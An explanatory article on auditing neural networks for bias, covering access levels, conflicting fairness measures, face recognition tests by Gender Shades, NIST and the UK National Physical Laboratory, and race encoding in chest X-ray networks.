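# Technical audits of neural networks for bias: methods, access and limits

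## What an audit of a neural network examines

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numbers set during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Lenders use neural networks to score applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. An audit for bias examines whether such a network treats groups of people differently and, where possible, how the difference arises.

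Suppose a bank's network refuses applicants from one group more often than applicants from another. An auditor can compare the network's decisions across groups to find whether refusal rates differ and by how much. The auditor can also examine what produces the decisions, which means the network's code, the data used to develop it and the numbers inside it. This can sometimes show where the gap comes from. Neither method settles whether the gap is unfair, for reasons that are partly mathematical.

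### How a network reaches a decision

A toy lending network has three inputs: income, existing debt and years at the current address, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The inputs feed two intermediate units, which feed one output. This layout is the network's architecture. Each connection has a weight, a number by which the network multiplies the value passing along it. In this example, the first unit computes 2 × income − debt, and the second computes debt − 2 × years at address. Both units replace a negative result with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The output is 2 × the first unit − 4 × the second.

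An applicant has income 0.6, debt 0.5 and years at address 0.2. The first unit comes to 0.7 and the second to 0.1. These are activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes one input. The raw output, called the logit, is 1.0. A standard formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.73, and the bank accepts anyone above 0.6. A second applicant has the same income and debt but moved house more recently, so years at address is 0.1. The second unit then comes to 0.3, the logit falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.55, and the bank refuses the application.

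This calculation does not use group membership. But if members of one group move house more often, years at address is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Protected attributes are traits, such as race, sex or age, on the basis of which the law restricts different treatment.

Training, rather than a person, set the weight of −2 on years at address. The developer starts with arbitrary weights, feeds in records of past borrowers, compares each score with what the borrower did, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The formula that measures the error is called the loss function, or training objective. After many thousands of rounds, the weights settle. They can then reflect any patterns in the old records, including the habits of the loan officers who decided whom to lend to.

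An auditor who has only the architecture can check whether race or sex is among the inputs. The auditor can also trace the connections to see where information can flow, since an input with no path to the output cannot affect it. Developers usually specify the training objective alongside the layout. The objective might be a low average error over all borrowers, in which case a small group has little effect on the average, or it might include a penalty on differences between groups.

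The architecture alone cannot reveal bias. If the −2 weight were zero, both applicants would score 0.35 and neither would get the loan. With the weight at −2, only the more settled applicant gets the loan, although the architecture is the same. The weights are not enough either without data about people, because if the two groups have the same address histories and other things are equal, the −2 changes both groups' scores by the same amount.

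The network is also only one part of the process that decides an application. The 0.6 threshold is separate from the network, and there may also be a filter that rejects incomplete forms or a loan officer who can overrule the score. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four British regulators describe the model as part of a wider "decision architecture" and say they are concerned with the whole process. They also warn that audit results can become outdated. Some firms retrain their models every week or even every day, and the earlier measurements may no longer hold after retraining.

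### Technical audits, outcome audits and access

The same regulators sort audits by what the auditor examines. A technical audit examines data, source code and method, and can include the loss function and the measures the developer used to control bias. An outcome audit, which the regulators call an empirical audit, measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. A governance audit checks whether an organisation has proper policies and has followed them. The regulators suggest the outcome audit as a first step, since it can find a problem with the outputs but does not generally reveal why it exists or how to fix it.

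An outcome audit may use either test cases that the auditor assembles or the system's decisions about real people. A system may pass a laboratory test and still perform badly in use, according to the German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

An auditor's options also depend on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that most of the later literature uses. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For the toy network, that means making up applicants and submitting them. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) further separates auditors who see only the decision from those who see the score or the logit. When the bank accepts one applicant and refuses the other, an auditor needs the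 score to learn that the refused applicant missed by 0.05.

White-box access lets the auditor read and change the weights and activations. With it, the auditor can find the −2, set it to zero and see which applicants' scores change. Grey-box access reveals only some of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation, internal tests and details of deployment. It would show whose loans the training records describe, and perhaps why the developers included years at address as an input. An auditor can have either white-box or outside-the-box access without the other, so one who can read every weight may still be unable to see the training records.

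Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that black-box access does not expose trade secrets, and that the same audit still works after the developer replaces the underlying algorithm. Black-box access also allows tests on people who have not yet applied, which a file of past decisions does not. Its weakness is that the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues add that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its underlying reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just those cases. How much access an audit needs is disputed and depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when estimating the gap between two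 groups' average outputs.

### Four meanings of bias

"The network is biased" can mean at least four different things, and an auditor needs different data to check each.

Bias can mean that selection rates differ between groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces this measure to the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under that rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny, though with few applicants a low ratio can also arise by chance. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. An auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group to check for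 it.

Bias can mean that error rates differ between groups. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or accept someone who will not. If each of these errors is equally common across groups, the system satisfies equalized odds, also called separation. To check this, an auditor also needs to know who was actually qualified. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which assumes an auditor who has only queries and the system's answers, therefore concentrates on demographic parity and considers error rates only where the auditor also knows the true answers.

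A third meaning concerns the reliability of a positive decision, measured as the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. This is easy to confuse with error rates, which are based on the share of qualified applicants the network accepts. Statisticians call the reliability measure the positive predictive value. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the term predictive parity when this value is equal across groups. For scores, the related idea is calibration, under which a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment whichever group the applicant belongs to.

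Finally, bias can mean that the decision changes when only the protected attribute changes. To test for this, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the group, and compares the decisions. This test comes closest to what most people mean by discrimination, but it is easy to pass. The toy network has no field for group, so the auditor has nothing to change and would miss an effect that runs through years at address. A stricter version is counterfactual fairness, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits to Kusner and colleagues. Here the auditor estimates what the decision would have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group all along, with whatever address history would then have followed. This requires a causal model of how group membership shapes people's lives, and reasonable people will disagree about that model.

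### Why the measures conflict

A more realistic network at the same bank might accept 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups. Half of the applicants in group A are qualified, compared with a fifth of those in group B. The figures below are for 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 160 |
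| Unqualified and accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The network treats the two groups equally on error rates, since a qualified applicant has the same chance of acceptance in either group. It does badly on selection rates, with an impact ratio of 24/45, or 0.53, far below four-fifths. It also fails on reliability, because a third of the accepted applicants in group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth in group A. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat the same acceptance differently depending on the applicant's group. The auditor can't run the remaining test from the table and would have to resubmit applications.

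The bank could equalize the selection rates only by making many wrong decisions. Raising group B's rate to 45% would mean accepting 450 people when only 200 are qualified, so the bank would lend to at least 250 unqualified applicants. That is at least 31% of the unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A, and most of the accepted applicants in group B would then be unqualified. Lowering group A's rate to 24% would mean turning away at least 260 of its 500 qualified applicants.

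Fixing the reliability widens the selection gap. If the network still accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in group B, it can accept only 20 of the 800 unqualified ones while keeping the qualified share of accepted applicants at 89%. The selection rate in group B then falls to 18% and the impact ratio to 0.40.

No cleverer network gets around this, short of a perfect one. Chouldechova derives an equation that ties the quantities together for any yes-or-no classifier:

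$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the share of unqualified people whom the network accepts, FNR is the share of qualified people whom it refuses, and PPV is the share of accepted people who are qualified. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who are qualified. In the example, p/(1−p) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If PPV is the same in both groups, this fourfold difference means that FPR, FNR or both must differ.

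Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, which came from Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with rates that far apart, a label that is equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates for each.

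*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores. In the loan example, if the scores are calibrated within each group, they must add up to the number of qualified people in that group, which is 500 for group A and 200 for group B. Suppose also that the average score of unqualified applicants, x, is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of qualified applicants, y. Then 500x + 500y = 500 for group A and 800x + 200y = 200 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the network predicts perfectly. Imperfect scores can meet all the conditions only if the base rates are equal, which makes the two equations the same. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores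 are produced, so it applies equally to a panel of human loan officers.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates also conflict. Equal error rates mean that the network accepts the same share t of qualified applicants and the same share f of unqualified applicants in both groups. If 50% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, equal selection rates then require 0.5t + 0.5f = 0.2t + 0.8f, which holds only when t = f. The network would then accept qualified and unqualified applicants equally often, as random selection does. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same result.

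Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a system that meets every criterion on the list will fail some other one. But they count almost any quantity whose average could differ between the groups as a criterion, so the one the system fails may not matter to anyone. The result still means that an auditor should report which criteria a system met, without calling it fair.

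The choice between measures depends on what the decision does to people and who is harmed by mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives some plausible pairings. When a screening test only triggers a second look, it may make sense to equalise the rate of missed cases. When a court detains people, false positives matter most, because each one means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any measure, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An auditor with the right data can report all the measures with little extra work. To declare a pass or a fail, the auditor needs a standard from a legislature, a regulator or the client, and it is worth asking which of them supplied it.

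### Disparity, cause and responsibility

The table shows a disparity but not its cause, and more counting only partly helps the auditor find the cause. Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were 1.72 times as high. Those factors are therefore associated with part of the gap, but the calculation does not show what produces the rest, or why the factors themselves differ between the groups.

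Moritz Hardt and colleagues, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), construct two situations with different causal structures but the same statistics for outcome, group and score. No test that uses only those three quantities can tell the two situations apart. Adding the input features hardly helps unless the auditor makes assumptions about what the features mean and what causes what.

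A technical audit can partly get around this by running an experiment. With white-box access to the toy network, the auditor sets the weight on years at address to zero, scores everyone again and measures how much of the gap disappears. The result is good evidence about how the network turns its inputs into a disparity, but no evidence about why one group moves house more often.

The cause may also lie in the data used to measure errors. The loan example assumes that 20% of group B are qualified, but a real bank does not know this, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. COMPAS has the same problem. The outcome of interest is reoffending, but the data record only the offenders whom the police identify. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that agencies cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more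 often than from another, the measured base rates and every error rate that an auditor computes from them are wrong, so equal error rates are weak evidence of equal treatment.

To assign responsibility, an auditor needs evidence about what people did, such as who chose years at address as an input, whether anyone tested for a gap before launch, and how they responded if they found one. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or show whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box access helps because it lets auditors trace a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision. Responsibility may still be shared. If a vendor trained the network and the bank set the threshold at 0.6, both contributed to the refusals, and a court or regulator would have to decide how much blame each bears.

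## Face recognition: error rates measured from outside

The best-known audit of commercial neural networks, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), used only black-box access. It tested three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face. This task is face classification, whereas face recognition judges whether two photographs show the same person. Results for one task do not necessarily hold for the other, but the audit method is much the same.

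### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The photograph collections researchers then used for testing contained few people with dark skin. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru built a set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced by sex and skin type. They labelled sex from names, titles and appearance. They classified skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, then grouped the steps into lighter and darker.

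They then sent every photograph to the programs of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service, and counted the errors. For darker-skinned women the error rate was 34.7% at IBM, 34.5% at Face++ and 20.8% at Microsoft. For lighter-skinned men it was at most 0.8% at all three. Face++ got only 0.7% of darker-skinned men wrong, so an audit that reported error rates by skin type and by sex separately would have hidden much of its failure on darker-skinned women.

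Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the first audit had named the companies, and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publicly naming the companies prompted them to reduce their error rates, although Amazon and Kairos have no earlier figures for comparison.

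The improvement might also have been partly specific to the test, since the companies now knew how the auditors would measure them. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's programs, along with an open-source one, on a different collection of photographs. All three were least accurate on African-American women, which gives some reason for caution about the improvement.

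### From a face to a score

A face recognition program first finds the face in a picture and locates the eyes. It then rotates, scales and crops the image so that every face sits in about the same position. A neural network turns the pixels of the cropped image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template or embedding. The individual numbers usually have no simple meaning, such as the width of the nose. The developer trains the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting its weights so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The trained network can also produce a list for someone who was not in those photographs.

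A common way to compare two lists is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose each list has only three numbers, and the photograph of an unknown person gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). One photograph in the database gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), so its score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.8, the program reports the first as a possible match and drops the second. Vendors calculate and rescale their scores differently, so a score of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in every product.

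The effect of using one threshold for everybody depends on how well the network separates the faces in each group. If the training photographs included few people from group B, the network may have learned to place different people from that group too close together. Suppose the program searches for people who are not in the database and records the highest score from each search. These scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, but the average is 0.5 for group A and 0.6 for group B. The table gives the share of searches that return a false match.

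| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.13 points | 43 |

A higher threshold reduces false matches in both groups and shrinks the difference between their rates, but increases the ratio. A vendor could accurately quote the smaller difference while a critic accurately quotes the larger ratio. The operator could equalize the rates by using 0.7 for group A and 0.8 for group B, but would have to sort people by race or sex before each search and treat them differently on that basis. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids this but misses more true matches.

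### Large-scale tests in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests face recognition on a far larger scale. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST runs on government photographs without reading the source code. The agency's 2019 report on demographic effects, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and were generally higher for women than for men. They were high for East Asian faces in most algorithms, but not in some from Chinese developers. This suggests that training data matters, although NIST did not have the training data to check.

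Large ratios between groups' error rates seem to have persisted. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, repeats a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. According to that figure, even the best system of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The figure compares two groups far apart in age, sex and origin, and it is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching millions of photographs.

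### The UK police test

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs that officers took of people they detained. An investigator submits a probe image, such as a still from a security camera, and software from Cognitec returns the most similar faces. The official *Summary* (2025) of the software's test reports about 25,000 searches a month.

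The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to run the test reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from acting and extras agencies, and who stated their own sex and ethnicity. The laboratory added their photographs to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. In the second kind of search, any face that scores above the match threshold is a false positive.

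Differences between groups appeared only when the laboratory applied a threshold. Without one, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and no group did noticeably worse, so an auditor who tested only this setting would have found no disparity. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person searched for is not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
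|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results follow the same pattern as the bell-curve example. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the difference in error rate between Black and white people fell from 39 percentage points to 5.5, while the ratio rose from about 4 to more than 100. The rate also differed by age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

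At a threshold of 0.90, the software no longer produced false positives, but it missed some groups more often than others. It found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers, with a rate of 83.0% for Black men. When the software misses a match, the police fail to identify the person in the probe image, whereas a false positive can draw someone else, whose custody photograph is on file, into an investigation.

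Newspapers reported the comparison between Black women and white women at 0.80, 9.9% against 0.1%, or almost 100 to one. The gap is real, but the ratio is unreliable because the test included 82 white women with about ten searches each. At that sample size, 0.1% is roughly one false positive, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio greatly. The figure for Black women is also uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 points, but even its lower end is far above the rate for white women.

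The laboratory counts a system as equitable if it finds no statistically significant difference between groups, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. At a setting of 0.85, the false-positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The laboratory judged the variation at that setting too small to be significant. With ten times as many volunteers, the same rates might well have counted as a disparity.

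### The setting in use and the government's response

The police had already tried a higher threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents showing that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a threshold that significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. The fall would have included both wrong faces removed from the results and true matches lost, and the documents do not separate the two.

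The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. The official *Summary* puts the rate of correct matches at the police setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. At those thresholds, at least a tenth of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false positive. The *Summary* describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

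The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the laboratory's report came out in December 2025. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then, the government had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches. Police also reissued their training and guidance.

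In late 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, promises that forces can begin to adopt it in 2027. The document calls the algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". The more careful wording of a year earlier described an algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation. A test of this kind can support the earlier claim, though that claim holds only if forces keep to those settings. The government has also proposed requiring independent bias testing of police technology and creating a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

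### What causes the disparity

These tests show that one version of the software made more errors for some groups than for others on a given set of photographs and at a given threshold. This is enough to justify changing the threshold or the product, but it does not explain why the errors occur.

The threshold controls how large the disparity is but only partly explains it, because the scores already differ between groups before the threshold is applied. Image quality is a less likely cause in the laboratory's test than it would be in police work, because the volunteers were all photographed in the same kinds of ways. Even so, a camera may record less detail in darker skin under the same light. An auditor could investigate this without access to the system's internals by photographing the same people under different lighting and searching again.

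Research on sex classification suggests that skin colour itself causes few of the programs' errors, though many readers assumed otherwise because Gender Shades grouped faces by skin type. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites work by Muthukumar that found skin type had minimal effect on the programs' decisions. Other features that vary between the groups may matter more. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes an experiment that masked parts of the face. The results pointed to the region around the nose but did little to establish which features are responsible.

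With access to the training data, an auditor could count how many people from each group it contains and compare the quality of their photographs. The auditor could also check whether any test images were used in training, which would inflate the test results. A shortage of Black women in the data might correlate with errors on their faces, but that wouldn't show that the shortage caused the errors. An auditor who also had the weights could train the network further on a more balanced set and measure whether false positives fell, and could trace which parts of an image make the templates of two strangers more similar. Neither kind of access would show how the police use the results.

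### From the test to police searches

The real database is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's, and every extra photograph adds another chance of a false match. If two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and each comparison is independent, a search of 180,000 photographs returns a false match about 16% of the time, and a search of 19 million almost always does. The laboratory's rates therefore probably understate how often a police search at the same threshold returns a wrong face.

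The probe images police use are also worse than the laboratory's, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the police inspectorate found users submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* reports that Police Scotland searched the national database with 3,813 probe images in 2023–24, and that almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead. Many of the people in those images may never have had a custody photograph, so this is not a miss rate. But Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a sizeable portion of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 were also too poor to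 use.

The results also depend on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 37% of these candidates when the probe images were spread evenly over the six groups, and 9% when the images were in proportion to arrests. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the probe images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the totals, but Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation, so their share of the false candidates was still about nine times their share of the arrests. This may be partly because the test database contained as many Black women as white men.

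With a related police tool, officers in South Wales can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for the face on the spot, using different software. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers chose to scan in 2025, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. Equal error rates for every group would not remove this disparity, because officers choose whom to scan. The force scanned only 271 people, and the figures do not show whether officers had good reasons in each case.

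Under official policy, a match is a lead that a trained operator and then an investigator must check. The laboratory left this human review out of its test, so its false-positive rates don't measure how often people are wrongly suspected. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match. The inspectors later found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that officers relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases.

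The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. An auditor could work out how many of those matches were wrong, and for whom, only with a record of each search and of what the investigation later established. But the inspectors found that forces did not always log their searches.

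## Chest X-ray networks: race and sex in internal representations

The auditors of police face recognition software measured a disparity without seeing the network that produced it. Researchers who study chest X-ray networks usually train the networks themselves on public hospital data, so they can read every weight and activation, but their results concern research networks more than products in use. They have found that a network trained only to detect disease also carries information about the patient's race and sex. This finding gives an auditor a reason to test the network further, but it does not by itself show that race affects any diagnosis.

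### Missed disease and predictable race

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on 707,626 X-rays from three American hospitals, using only the images as input. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a network labels as having "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health, whose hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, the network instead missed disease more often in men and in people over 80.

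The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the network was selectively labelling these patients healthy, since a network that was just worse at reading their scans would make more errors of both kinds. But the same pattern would appear if one group's scores were higher overall and the same threshold was used for every group. A "no finding" result also tended to be more reliable for the groups with more missed disease. It was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones, because disease rates differ between the groups.

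Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a possible mechanism for bias. Radiologists generally consider this task impossible. The study measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was 0.94 to 0.99, and it was still 0.96 to 0.98 at hospitals whose images were not used in training.

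Several simple explanations did not account for how well the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the networks' AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. The networks also predicted race well from filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

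How networks predict race from chest X-rays is only partly known. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite later work that predicted race from the mix of grey levels alone, without their positions in the image. They also cite work that found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, contribute a good deal. Race is harder to predict from some other scans. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race.

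Gichoya and colleagues showed experimentally that an X-ray contains enough information to predict race. They concluded that medical networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but they did not measure any new disparity in diagnosis.

### How a probe works

A probe tests whether race can be predicted from the activations of a network trained without race labels. The auditor runs X-rays through the diagnostic network and records the activations in the layer just before the output. In DenseNet-121, a common design, this gives 1,024 numbers per image. The auditor keeps the network's weights fixed, trains a small classifier to predict race from these numbers, and tests the classifier on other patients. The auditor needs white-box access to the network and a record of each patient's race.

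A probe's AUC means little without a comparison. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) probed four networks for race using CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford.

| Network under the probe | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
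| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did as well on the network trained on ordinary photographs as on the disease networks, even though that network cannot have learned anything about race in X-rays. Much of what a probe detects may therefore come from the image itself and from the probe's own training. An auditor who reported only the 0.78 from the first row could easily suggest that the disease network had learned to recognise race.

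Even a probe that predicted the attribute perfectly would not show that the diagnosis depends on it. Suppose the layer before the output has two activations, a and b.

| Patient | a | b | Diagnosis score, a + b | Probe score, a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill woman | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Ill man | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Healthy woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The network classifies a patient as ill when a + b is above 4, and the probe classifies a patient as a woman when a − b is positive. Both are correct for all four patients. Both calculations use both activations, but the ill woman and the ill man have the same diagnosis score, so the diagnosis does not depend on sex.

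Suppose training had instead produced the diagnosis score 1.5a + 0.5b. The ill woman would score 7 and the ill man 5, and a threshold of 6 would miss the man. The probe's result would be the same, because the activations have not changed. To tell the two networks apart, the auditor has to look at the weights that produce the diagnosis, or alter the activations and see whether the score changes, as researchers have done with language models.

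### Testing whether the diagnosis uses race

Glocker and colleagues first examined how much of the underdiagnosis gap came from other differences between the racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of the scans of Black patients had no finding, compared with 29% for white patients, and the Black patients were about five years younger. Disease in younger patients may be less advanced and harder to see, so a network could miss it more often even if race played no part. The researchers therefore built new test sets, drawing scans at random with replacement so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates.

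| Measure | Collection | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Underdiagnosis | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected | CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected | MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

The underdiagnosis gap almost disappeared, but the gap in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. A shifted threshold explains part of it, since Black patients also had fewer false alarms for effusion. But on CheXpert, the network was also slightly worse at telling Black patients with an effusion from those without one. When the researchers trained a network on one hospital's data and tested it on the other's, the original gaps stayed much the same. They took this as a sign that the mix of test patients was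 responsible, though a bias shared by both hospitals' records could also explain it.

Resampling helps to test whether the network uses race, but it doesn't reduce the network's errors on real patients. The Black patients in the Boston collection are younger, and the network missed disease in 25% of those who were ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that such a gap harms the group even if lower disease rates explain it. A hospital that wants to use the network to decide which patients a doctor sees first should care more about the figures from before resampling.

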